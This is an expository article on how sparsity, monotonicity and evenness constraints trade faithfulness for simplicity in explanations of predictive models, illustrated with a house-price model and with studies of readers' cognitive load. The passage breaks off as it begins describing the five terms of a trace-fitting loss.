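# Faithfulness versus simplicity in explanations of predictive models: sparsity, monotonicity and evenness constraints

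## What explanations simplify and how faithfulness is measured

A predictive model is a function that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as a house's sale price or the chance that a borrower will default. Many accurate models combine their inputs in ways too intricate for a person to follow. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops readable explanations of such models. These explanations are usually simpler than the models, so they can misstate what the models do. Anyone who designs one has to decide how much misstatement to accept to make it easier to read.

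Much of that decision is about which constraints to place on the explanation's form. Sparsity limits the number of features an explanation shows or changes. Monotonicity keeps a value moving in one direction, and evenness divides a change into steps of similar size. All three constraints aim to make an explanation easier to understand, but they can also make it less faithful to the model.

A home buyer might want to know why a model predicts a particular price for a house. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model on house sales in King County, which includes Seattle. The model predicts price from six attributes: number of bathrooms, living area, build grade, age, condition and distance to downtown. Its predictions differ from the sale price by $107,800 on average. For one house in the study, which is 106 years old, has 910 square feet of living area and is 2.34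 miles from downtown, the model predicts a price of $504,600.

### Forms of explanation

The shortest answer is a feature attribution, a list that gives each input a score for its part in the output. It might give this house a positive dollar amount for being close to downtown and a negative one for being small. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a reader can't get from inputs to a prediction with such a list alone. The reader also needs a rule for combining the scores, usually addition.

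A stand-in model, often called a surrogate, has the rule built in because it is a simpler function that takes the same inputs and returns its own prediction. The widely used method LIME builds one for each case. It makes up houses slightly different from the one in question, gets the model's predicted price for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most similar houses the most weight. The formula's coefficients also serve as a feature attribution, so the two forms overlap a good deal in practice.

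A counterfactual case is a hypothetical input together with the model's output for it, such as the same house with 1,200 square feet and the price the model would then give. Researchers have mostly used counterfactuals to show people how to reverse a decision, for instance how much debt a refused borrower would have to pay off. Zhang and colleagues use them as intermediate steps from a similar house with a known price to the house in question.

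Different forms of explanation leave out different things. A linear stand-in replaces a curve with a straight line. An attribution usually drops interactions between inputs, such as an extra bathroom adding more value to a large house than to a small one. A counterfactual case is exact, since its output comes straight from the model, but it gives no information about any other case.

### Measuring faithfulness

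Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's own predictions, whether or not those predictions are true. Write f(x) for the model's prediction on case x, and g(x) for the value that the explanation implies. Unfaithfulness, in the form that Zhang and colleagues use, is the mean absolute error between the two over N cases:

U(g) = (1/N) Σ |g(xₙ) − f(xₙ)|

Replacing f(xₙ) with the actual price yₙ measures an explanation's accuracy about the world rather than its faithfulness to the model. Suppose the old house sells for $560,000. An explanation that implies $510,000 is $5,400 from the model's prediction and $50,000 from the sale price, while one that implies $555,000 is $50,400 from the prediction and only $5,000 from the sale price. The second is more useful for pricing the house, but the first is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the model, because it reproduces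 the model's mistake and so gives a chance of spotting it.

The two errors limit each other, since |g − y| ≤ |g − f| + |f − y|. For houses where the model is off by $107,800 on average, an explanation with a mean unfaithfulness of $10,000 can be at most $117,800 from the sale price on average.

Other measures suit explanations that assign a weight to each feature, forming a vector w. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) describes two. Function matching compares the weighted sum of the inputs with the prediction. Gradient matching compares the weights with the model's gradient ∇f, the rate at which the prediction changes with each feature.

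Function matching: Σ |wₙ·xₙ − f(xₙ)|²

Gradient matching: Σ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖²

Measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is better. For example, a toy model with one feature, living area x in thousands of square feet, might predict price in thousands of dollars as f(x) = 100x². It prices a 2,000-square-foot house at 400, and at that size the price rises at a rate of 400 per extra thousand square feet. One explanation might give living area a weight of 200, and another a weight of 400.

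| Weight | Implied price | Function-matching loss | Gradient-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $400,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 400 | $800,000 | 160,000 | 0 |

Either weight is defensible. A weight of 200 gives the model's price for the house at its current size. A weight of 400 does not, but it better estimates the effect of adding space. For another 100 square feet, it gives an increase of $40,000, close to the model's $41,000, while a weight of 200 gives $20,000. Adding a constant term removes the conflict at this house, because the line 400x − 400 matches both the model's price and its slope there. The conflict returns when the explanation has to cover a range of sizes. The line 500x − 600 matches the model's price at both 2,000 and 3,000 square feet, while the line 400x − 400 has the exact slope at 2,000 square feet but is $100,000 too low at 3,000.

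Real measures conflict in the same way. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines this as rank non-equivalence, where two measures rank explanations of the same model output in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cites tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method ranked best by one measure was often ranked worst by another. In the benchmark *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), measures that alter an image pixel by pixel give similar rankings to measures that correlate attribution scores with the model's outputs, but measures designed to fix known flaws in those give notably different rankings. A claim that an explanation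 is faithful therefore means little without the name of the measure.

Even absolute error can overstate an explanation's faithfulness, because the method that computes g(x) from the explanation may do calculations that a reader can't. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found this problem in explanations of image classifiers that refer to concepts such as a car's tyre or headlight. Some earlier evaluations rebuilt the classifier's internal representation from the concepts and ran it through the rest of the original classifier. The scores were high, but a reader could not do that computation from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja used a simple linear formula instead, and added a sanity check that explanations should score worse as their concepts become more random. The earlier measures failed this check, and several well-regarded methods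 were not faithful under the linear measure. In the house example, g(x) should therefore be a price that a reader can work out from what the explanation shows.

### Faithfulness and simplicity in one objective

A designer who wants an explanation to be both faithful and simple can write both wishes into one quantity and minimise it. Tadesse and colleagues give the general form, a weighted sum with one term for each property. With unfaithfulness set apart from the rest, it reads:

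choose g to minimise U(g) + λ₁P₁(g) + λ₂P₂(g) + …

Each P is a penalty that grows as the explanation gets harder to read in some respect, and each λ is a regularisation weight that sets how strongly the penalty counts. Zhang and colleagues use penalties for sparsity, monotonicity, evenness and disjointness (changing each feature at most once).

The weight λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a simpler explanation. Suppose an explanation that shows all six house attributes is off by $5,000, one that shows three is off by $9,000, and the penalty is the number of attributes. At λ = $1,000 per attribute, the totals are $11,000 and $12,000, so the longer explanation is preferred. At λ = $2,000, they are $17,000 and $15,000, so the shorter one is preferred. The totals are equal at about λ = $1,333. There are methods for choosing such weights, but the penalties are only proxies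 for cognitive load, the mental effort of reading and using an explanation, and the formula doesn't guarantee that they track it.

### Why the trade-off exists

A constraint on form rules out some explanations and admits no new ones. If the most faithful explanation survives, the lowest achievable unfaithfulness stays where it was. If it does not, the lowest achievable unfaithfulness can rise or, where another explanation ties with it, stay level. It cannot fall. In symbols, if S is a subset of G, then

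min U(g) over G ≤ min U(g) over S.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) applies this argument to interpretable classifiers, where the error is error about the world. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves the same for explanations, showing that raising a cap on their complexity never raises the smallest possible error.

Penalties behave much like hard constraints. Take a single penalty P, and let a be the best explanation at weight λ and b the best at a larger weight μ. Since each is best at its own weight,

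U(a) + λP(a) ≤ U(b) + λP(b)

U(b) + μP(b) ≤ U(a) + μP(a)

Adding the two inequalities gives (μ − λ)(P(b) − P(a)) ≤ 0, so b is at least as simple as a. Substituting this into the upper inequality gives U(a) ≤ U(b), so b is also no more faithful. With several penalties, the guarantee is weaker because raising one weight cannot lower the sum of unfaithfulness and the other weighted penalties, but could in principle lower unfaithfulness alone.

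All this concerns the best explanation that exists, which an algorithm may not find. Dziugaite and colleagues split the error of a learned classifier into the lowest error possible within its class and the extra error that comes from learning on limited data. A narrower class can raise the first and reduce the second, so a constrained learner is sometimes more accurate. This effect is probably smaller for explanations, because they are learned from the model's own predictions, and getting more of those only requires more queries.

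The constraint does not reduce faithfulness when the model already has the required shape. If the price model is linear, a linear stand-in copies it exactly, and the same weights apply to every house. Tadesse and colleagues note that faithfulness, low complexity, smoothness (similar scores for similar features) and robustness (similar explanations for similar cases) cannot all be optimal at once unless the model is linear. Some constraints can still reduce faithfulness to a linear model, for example when the model has six non-zero weights and the explanation may show only three.

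### How much a simpler explanation must miss

The argument from shrinking sets doesn't settle whether a simpler explanation has to be wrong. Rao addresses this question using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao proves that any explanation whose complexity is below the model's by more than a fixed constant must differ from the model on at least one input (the complexity gap theorem). If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's short program would also compute the model. That is impossible because the model's shortest program is longer.

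The theorem's assumptions matter more than its proof. It covers only explanations that are functions over every possible input, so it doesn't rule out a local explanation that is exact for every house anyone asks about. It uses program length to measure how hard an explanation is for a person to understand, which is doubtful because a short program can be baffling. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general. The theorem guarantees only that the explanation differs from the model on at least one input. Rao derives a minimum for the worst error, equal to the smallest amount by which any output can differ from the right one. This minimum is one dollar for prices in whole dollars and zero for outputs that can take any real value.

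A much stronger claim in the same paper is that, for a random yes/no function of n bits, with high probability every explanation shorter than about 2ⁿ − n bits errs on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right as stated, because for large n, a program that stores nine-tenths of the answers and guesses "no" for the rest is shorter than that and errs on about one input in twenty. The counting in the proof supports the claim only for explanations of up to roughly 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits.

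Rao's result for models whose output changes at a limited rate is closer to the house-price case. One can divide the input space into a grid and give one price for each cell, and a finer grid gives a smaller error. With d features, halving the guaranteed error multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ, or 64 for the six house attributes. The grid gives only an upper bound on the complexity needed, since a linear price model satisfies the same condition and takes seven numbers to write down. How much a given model loses under a given constraint still has to be measured.

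### The case for using a simple model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using simplified explanations in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong in places. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin argues that people can't trust either the explanation or the model if they can't tell which explanations are wrong.

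Rudin also questions the definition of faithfulness, because an explanation can match a model's predictions while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that race had an effect alongside age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. A low mean absolute error would not have exposed the problem. Gradient matching or a test on hypothetical people who differ only in race might have, but both need access to the model.

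Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. On structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but readable models let the team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the rule that Rudin draws from such cases, that black boxes should not be used for decisions that deeply affect lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate, a condition that would rarely, if ever, be met.

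One reply is that this depends on the task. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, which has to be checked case by case. Kumar and Ahuja, who work on images, report that inherently interpretable models often do worse than black boxes. Predicting house prices is closer to the kind of task Rudin focuses on. Before anyone explains the King County model, it is probably worth training a readable model on the same sales to see whether its error is much larger than $107,800. Still, many people who need an explanation, such as a bank's applicants, have no say in which model is used.

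The 90% argument is also somewhat weaker when the output is a number. Anyone with access to the model can compute both f(x) and g(x) for a given house and print the gap beside the explanation, so the reader can see how closely the two agree for that house. The COMPAS problem remains, because the gap does not show whether the explanation picks out the right features.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, questions whether a wrong explanation is therefore unusable. Scientists often explain things with deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact, which is false but hardly matters at low pressure and high temperature. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km and deposits from farms much farther. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. Sullivan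 borrows a theory of idealisation from philosophy of science, under which a distortion is legitimate when it affects only factors that make no difference to the outcome. This suggests testing an explanation by removing the features it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model's decision stays the same.

Sullivan defends simplified explanations in principle but is fairly critical of the ones in use. LIME and SHAP, a related attribution method based on game theory, can be manipulated to hide the most important feature, and Sullivan finds that these methods and counterfactual explanations run a real risk of failing as idealisations. The requirement for a successful idealisation is stricter than a low average error. For example, an explanation of the old house's price may leave out the house's condition only if it makes no real difference to the $504,600.

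## How an explanation's complexity burdens its reader

Leaving the house's condition out of an explanation makes sense only if it saves the reader some effort. Designers usually assume it does. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, justify their sparsity penalty as a way to reduce cognitive load. Experiments on people are needed to measure how much effort a simpler explanation saves.

### Measuring cognitive load

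Cognitive load falls mainly on working memory, which holds the few items a person is thinking about at one time. Psychologists often divide it into intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the subject, extraneous load, which comes from its presentation, and germane load, which comes from building lasting knowledge. Designers of explanations mostly want to cut extraneous load. Extra time on a chart isn't a problem if the reader is learning more from it.

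According to *What does germane load mean?*, researchers measure load through people's own ratings, their performance on a task, or physiological signals. Ratings are common and easy to collect. *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* describes the most popular scale, a single question with nine possible answers from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high mental effort". *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) explains that a longer questionnaire, NASA-TLX, splits workload into mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. People give such ratings after the task, and *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* warns that the results seem to depend on when and how often researchers ask. So far, researchers have tried to separate the three kinds of load only with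 ratings.

Performance measures include reading time, recall and the share of correct answers. Reading time is easy to record online, but the recorded time can include time spent on other things. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations of charts, did not treat page time as a measure of load because the timer kept running while participants entered ratings, and they could switch to another browser tab.

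Measures of load don't always agree. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that people who read computer code with AI assistance had reaction times that indicated a higher load, even though, as the title suggests, the work felt easier. An explanation can also be useful despite imposing a high load. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), counterfactual explanations helped participants judge security alerts more accurately, but they took extra time and received the highest workload ratings. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations lowered people's ratings of mental demand compared with no explanation, but the ratings did not differ significantly among three formats.

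### Long rules, repeated terms and new concepts

"Complexity" covers several things that a designer could penalise, and they don't all burden the reader equally. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared three of them using decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The team wrote the rules by hand about imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Under a typical rule, an alien that is calm, or grumpy on a rainy day, wants dairy or vegetables. Participants saw the rules, a recommended meal and some facts about an alien, and judged whether the meal fitted. A second version used the same logic with medicines instead of foods.

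The experiments on length used 2, 6 or 10 lines of rules, with 2 or 5 terms in the part of each rule that gives the recommendation. The experiments on new concepts introduced one to five concepts. For example, one line might define an alien as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news, and later lines would use "windy". The experiments on repetition varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules. The team recruited 100 people for each of six experiments and analysed data from the 452 who got enough practice questions right.

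*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger round with two more tasks and 900 recruits, of whom 367 remained after screening. In one task, participants used the rules to work out a recommendation. In the other, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. The table shows how many seconds, on average, each change to the explanation added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

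| Change to the rules | 2018, foods | 2018, medicines | 2019, foods | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Writing a concept out instead of naming it | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

New concepts burden readers the most. In the 2019 round, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from 2 lines to 10 added about 9. The effect of new concepts was statistically clear with both foods and medicines, and repetition had no clear effect with either. The paper's text reports a significant effect of length only for foods, but its p-values show one for medicines instead. Difficulty ratings followed the same order as the times. On a five-point scale, each new concept added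 about 0.2 points and each line 0.05.

Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 round, probably because the team told participants to put accuracy before speed. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, describes pilot studies in which time limits made answers much less accurate. Complex explanations would therefore probably lead hurried readers to make more mistakes.

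The study's design partly explains why new concepts burdened participants more than extra lines did. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer, so a fifth concept added a step of reasoning, while a tenth line often added only text to skip.

Both teams had expected named concepts to help, but people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the definition was written out in full wherever it applied (last row of the table). Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

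Counting features or lines can therefore mislead a designer. Merging a house's build grade and condition into one "quality" score would shorten the explanation by one feature, but the reader would have to learn what the score means and might well take longer. Lage and colleagues also point out that researchers who build decision sets have put much of their effort into reducing overlap between rules, which is roughly the kind of repetition that burdened readers little.

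### Counting the pieces of a chart

Explanations of prices are more often charts than rules, and charts need a different count. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, developed one, along with a method for producing charts with a chosen load. They start from a generalised additive model (GAM), which predicts an outcome by adding up one function per feature:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

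A generalized additive model shows each feature's function as a line graph. A reader can look up a house's living area on one graph and its age on another, then add the results. This is accurate, but a dozen wiggly graphs are hard to take in. A sparse linear model is much easier to read, since it drops the weakest features and gives each of the others a single multiplier, which a bar can show. COGAM combines the two by drawing curves for some features and bars for others, and leaving out the rest.

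The unit of effort is the visual chunk, a stretch of curve between two turning points. It comes from research on graph reading, in which people took longer over graphs with more changes of trend, above all reversals. A curve with n turning points has n + 1 chunks, so a line that rises, falls and rises again has three. A curve that bends without ever turning back counts as one. The cognitive load CL of a whole display is then proportional to a weighted sum:

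CL ∝ C + αL + βB

C is the total number of chunks in the curved graphs, L is the number of straight-line graphs and B is the number of bars. The weights α and β give the effort of a straight-line graph and of a bar, relative to one chunk of a curve. Features that are not displayed add nothing.

For the six house attributes, a display of six curves with three turning points each would have a load of 24. A display of two curves with one turning point each, and bars for the other four attributes, would have a load of 4 + 4β.

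### Searching for lighter charts

To fit the curves, Abdul and colleagues minimise prediction error plus a smoothing penalty:

Σ (yₙ − g(xₙ))² + λ Σ ∫ hᵢ″(t)² dt

The second derivative h″ is the rate at which a curve's slope changes. It is zero for a straight line and large where the curve bends sharply, so a higher λ makes every curve straighter but reduces accuracy somewhat.

This penalty measures how much a curve bends, which differs from how many turning points it has. The toy price curve 100x², with living area x running from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, never turns and counts as one chunk, yet its penalty is 80,000. A ripple of only $1,000 up and down that repeats three times over the same range has six turning points and seven chunks, but its penalty is about 7,900. Smoothing alone doesn't guarantee few chunks. COGAM fits many versions of the explanation, counts the chunks in each,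 and lets the designer choose among them.

Each feature can be absent, linear or curved, so 12 features give 3¹² = 531,441 combinations for a single value of λ. COGAM uses a greedy search, which follows a fixed order instead of trying every combination. It drops features in order of their mutual information with the outcome, lowest first. A feature's mutual information measures how much knowing that feature alone reduces uncertainty about the outcome. COGAM then makes the remaining features linear in order of how well a straight line already fits them, best first. With the order fixed, only the number of features of each type can vary, which leaves at most 91 combinations.

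Because the search evaluates each feature separately, it could keep both living area and number of bathrooms even if they carry much the same information, or drop a feature that helps only alongside another. The remaining curves also tend to become wigglier to make up for the missing features. Abdul and colleagues counter this by raising the minimum λ as the search goes on.

### Calibrating the count against reading time

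The weights α and β came from a study of reading time. Abdul and colleagues made 27 displays from a standard dataset of Boston house prices, with 4, 8 or 12 features and with anywhere from none to all of them curved. The linear features appeared as either straight-line graphs or bars. Each participant studied one display, knowing that questions from memory would follow, and the survey recorded how long they took. After screening, 305 participants remained. The best-fitting formula was

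log(time) = 0.385 × curved graphs − 0.073 × chunks + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.049 × bars + other terms

The other terms are for the participant's age and recall accuracy, plus a constant. If the logarithm is natural, each straight-line graph added about 7% to reading time and each bar about 5%. People read bars faster than straight-line graphs, which supports the decision to draw linear features as bars.

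The negative coefficient on chunks means that, for a given number of curved graphs, more chunks went with less reading time. This is weak evidence against chunk counting, because the displays had a nearly fixed number of chunks per curve, about 3.4, and the regression could hardly separate the effect of chunks from the effect of curves. For the same reason, the calibration didn't really test whether an extra turning point slows a reader down.

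Abdul and colleagues merged the two terms into one that adds 0.039 per chunk. A straight-line graph then counts as α = 1.83 chunks. They suggest that people take in several chunks of a curve together.

The published value of β, 0.686, doesn't fit the load formula. It is close to the ratio of a bar to a straight-line graph, but β should be the ratio of a bar to a chunk, which is about 1.2. For the display with two curves and four bars, the load would be 6.7 with the published value and 8.9 with the corrected one. A designer who used the published value would favour bars over curves too strongly.

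### The trade-off on four datasets

Abdul and colleagues ran the search on two sets of house prices, from Boston and Ames, Iowa, and on data about concrete strength and wine quality. They measured accuracy on cases not used for fitting, using R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a formula accounts for.

Full GAMs were generally more accurate than sparse linear models and had a higher load, but the accuracy lost by reducing the load depended on the dataset. On two datasets, including the Boston prices, some COGAM versions were about as accurate as the full GAM, with a load as low as that of the sparse linear model. On another, every reduction in load also reduced accuracy. On the Ames prices, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the GAM, which suggests that many of the features have a nearly linear effect on price. Some COGAM versions there had similar accuracy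 and an even lower load than the sparse linear model, apparently because a few curves replaced a larger number of bars.

All these accuracy figures compare the explanation with actual outcomes, because the GAM itself makes the predictions and there is no separate model to explain. To explain a separate model, such as the one for King County, a designer could fit the curves to the model's predictions f(xₙ) instead of the actual prices yₙ. The chunk count, the load formula and the search would work as before, but the trade-off would probably change.

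Actual house prices include chance variation that no explanation should follow, so smoothing a curve or dropping a feature can improve accuracy on new houses. A model's predictions normally contain no such noise, since the same inputs give the same output. A bump in the model's price curve may be a mistake about houses, but a faithful explanation has to show it. Simplifying an explanation to reduce the reader's load is therefore more likely to reduce its faithfulness to the model than its accuracy on actual prices.

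Interactions between features, such as bathrooms and living area, are another obstacle because a sum of separate curves can't reproduce them, however many turning points the curves have. Even the most complex chart could then differ from the model's predictions by some minimum amount. Results on the two favourable datasets show that much of a chart's complexity can be unnecessary for predicting outcomes, but they don't measure how unfaithful a chart is to the model.

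### What readers gained and lost

The findings about readers carry over more directly, because a person reads a chart the same way whether its curves come from sale prices or from a model's predictions. In the main study, Abdul and colleagues compared a sparse linear model, a COGAM and a full GAM, all for the Boston prices. They chose a COGAM with roughly the accuracy of the GAM and the load of the linear model, so the study shows the method at its best. After screening, 398 participants each saw one of the three explanations, although the reported group sizes add up to only 381.

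Participants studied the charts for as long as they liked and then rated their mental effort. Next, they drew curves and set multipliers from memory for up to four features. The team converted each person's drawings into a formula and compared its predictions with those of the original charts. The resulting recall score in effect measures how faithfully the reader's memory reproduces the explanation. Participants also matched feature names to shapes. Finally, with the charts in view again, they answered questions about how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another.

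Participants read the COGAM and the linear model faster than the GAM and recalled both more accurately. The COGAM and the linear model did not differ significantly on either measure, but this does not show that they are equal. One participant who saw curves complained that some factors "didn't seem much different from random noise". Participants matched names to shapes easily with all three explanations, scoring about 3.2 out of 4 on average.

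The order reversed for questions about price changes. Errors were smallest with the GAM, larger with the COGAM and largest with the linear model. Several participants found it hard to calculate with multipliers, particularly negative ones, while a curve let them see the change directly. The bars took less effort to read, but the effort of using them offset part of that saving. The load formula covers only reading, so a designer who minimises it could produce a chart that readers remember well but struggle to apply. Effects on real decisions need separate tests.

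Self-rated effort did not differ significantly between the three explanations. The average was 5.77 on a seven-point scale, so most people may have found the task about as demanding as the scale allowed, and each person saw only one explanation, with no other to compare it to. The results for ease of understanding are hard to use because the paper's test results and summary conflict. In the test, the linear model and the COGAM were easier to understand than the GAM, but the summary calls the linear model the least easy.

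### How far a count can stand in for load

Later work supports counting turning points, at least for ratings of single charts. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the effort of reading curves on the nine-point scale, using 144 curves from three types of GAM. The number of turning points explained 73.2% of the variation in the average ratings, and its logarithm explained 86.4%. Their formula is

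load = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + turning points)

A curve with n turning points has n + 1 chunks in COGAM's terms, so this is the logarithm of the chunk count. The first turning point adds about 0.95 points to the rating and the twelfth only about 0.11. COGAM's formula gives every chunk the same weight, so it probably overstates the benefit of removing a few turning points from a very jagged curve, which would help less than going from one turning point to none.

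The 86.4% is not directly comparable with the much lower figure from COGAM's calibration, where the formula explained only about a third of the variation in reading time (R² = 0.34), even with age and recall accuracy included. Kruschel and colleagues averaged the ratings of at least 12 people for each curve, which removes most of the differences between people, while COGAM's formula was meant to predict how long one person would spend on a whole page of charts. When Kruschel and colleagues asked individuals which of two curves took more effort, the count of turning points agreed with 75.4% of the choices, disagreed with 15.6%, and was tied for the rest. Such counts seem good enough to rank charts for an average reader but poor at predicting an individual's effort.

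They also leave out what the charts are about. Kruschel and colleagues removed the context from their curves and showed them without the other features, while COGAM gives a familiar feature such as living area the same weight as an obscure one. *Incremental XAI* (2024) adds that COGAM optimises one explanation at a time and neglects people's ability to build up knowledge. Someone who has already read explanations for ten houses may find the eleventh much easier than we would expect from its chunk count.

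These studies also excluded many of the people they recruited. In COGAM, 77% of the 1,318 people who attempted the calibration study and 79% of the 1,858 who attempted the main study failed the screening. Kruschel and colleagues excluded 26 of their 83 recruits for failing a chart-reading test, and Lage and colleagues lost more than half of theirs. Some of these people were probably rushing to get paid, but Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users may not be able to interpret such charts well, and suggest plain text as a simpler option that might be less accurate. Their weights for curves, lines and bars come from people unusually good with charts, so an ordinary home buyer could find even the least demanding of the three explanations too hard.

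## Explaining a prediction step by step from a comparable case

Someone who struggles with charts may still follow an explanation that starts from a house that has already sold. Property appraisers value houses this way. They call the house in question the Subject and a similar house with a known price a Comparable. They take the Comparable's sale price, add or subtract an amount for each difference, and use the result as an estimate for the Subject. The State of Indiana's *2026 Level II Sales Comparison*, a training course for assessors, teaches them to adjust the Comparable and never the Subject. For example, if the Comparable has a fireplace and the Subject doesn't, the appraiser subtracts the value of a fireplace from the Comparable's price.

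A worked example from the Washington State Department of Revenue (2024) uses three sales. The first house sold for $175,000. The appraiser adds $10,500 for the time since the sale and $4,000 for the Subject's double garage, then subtracts $1,500 for a fireplace and $3,000 for amenities that the Subject lacks. The adjusted price is $185,000. The other two adjusted prices are $187,660 and $186,500, and the final estimate is $186,500.

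Appraisers are supposed to take these amounts from the market. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, prohibits using a rule-of-thumb adjustment of $20 per square foot when market analysis indicates $100 (*Adjustments to Comparable Sales*, 2025). The final estimate must also lie within the range of the adjusted prices.

Zhang and colleagues use this layout to explain a model, but they take the amounts from the model instead of the market. An adjustment of −$10,000 for age means that the model predicts a price about $10,000 lower for an older house, regardless of what buyers would pay.

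### Four ways to use the Comparables

The simplest explanation that Zhang and colleagues test is an average of the Comparables' prices, with more weight on those most similar to the Subject:

ȳ_s = Σ ρ_c y_c / Σ ρ_c

y_c is the price of Comparable c, and ρ_c is its similarity to the Subject. For the 106-year-old house with a prediction of $504,600, the study's interface shows two Comparables that sold for $600,000 and $710,000. Their similarity scores are 46% and 54%, so their weighted average price is $659,400. That is $154,800 above the model's prediction, probably in large part because both Comparables are bigger than the Subject and the average doesn't adjust for size.

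A linear regression does account for such differences. It fits one weight per attribute and a constant to the Comparables' sale prices, then applies the formula to the Subject. But with six attributes and a constant, it needs at least seven Comparables to determine all seven unknowns. In the study's tutorial, the regression adds only $18,600 for an extra thousand square feet, although both Comparables sold for about $500 per square foot.

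Linear adjustments are closer to a real appraisal. LIME fits a linear formula around each Comparable, and the formula's weights determine how much to add or subtract for each difference. The adjusted prices then go into the same weighted average as before. This works well when the Subject is close to the Comparable, but farther away the straight line can be far from the model's curve.

Zhang and colleagues propose trace adjustments, which follow the curve in several short straight segments. A trace is a sequence of hypothetical cases that leads from a Comparable to the Subject. Each case differs a little from the one before it, and the reader sees how much each change adds to or subtracts from the price.

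### Building the trace

A trace is a sequence of cases χ₀, χ₁, …, χ_T. The end points are fixed, so χ₀ has the attributes of the Comparable and χ_T has those of the Subject. Training determines the cases in between.

Each stretch between neighbouring cases has its own linear formula:

ỹ_τ(x) = w_τ·x + b_τ

The vector w_τ holds one weight per attribute, and b_τ is a constant. Neighbouring formulas must give the same price for the case where they meet, or the price would jump without any change in the house. This continuity condition is w_τ·χ_τ + b_τ = w_{τ+1}·χ_τ + b_{τ+1}, which gives

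b_{τ+1} = b_τ + (w_τ − w_{τ+1})·χ_τ

The cases, the weights and the first constant therefore determine all the other constants.

Adding stretches reduces the error in the toy model 100x², where price and living area are in thousands. Suppose the Comparable has 1,000 square feet and the Subject has 3,000, so the model predicts $100,000 and $900,000. A linear adjustment that uses the model's slope at the Comparable gives $500,000 for the Subject, which is $400,000 too low. A trace with one intermediate house of 2,000 square feet could use the formulas 300x − 200 and 500x − 600. Both give $400,000 for the intermediate house, and the second gives exactly $900,000 for the Subject. Between the three houses, the trace is off by at most $25,000. A single straight line from the Comparable to the Subject would be off by up to $100,000, so halving the length of the stretches cuts the largest error to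 a quarter but doubles the number of steps for the reader.

A trace can also reflect interactions between features, because the step that adds a bathroom can show what a bathroom is worth in a house of the size reached at that point. The bathroom might be worth less if an earlier step shrinks the house, so the amounts depend on the order of the steps.

Zhang and colleagues fit a separate trace for each pair of Comparable and Subject. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. The parameters are the weights, the intermediate cases and the starting constant, and the targets are the model's predictions rather than sale prices. Only the attributes of the Comparable and the Subject stay fixed. The trace's prices for these two cases are fitted like the others, so they can differ from the model's.

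### The five terms of the loss

The loss combines unfaithfulness with four penalties, each with its own weight:

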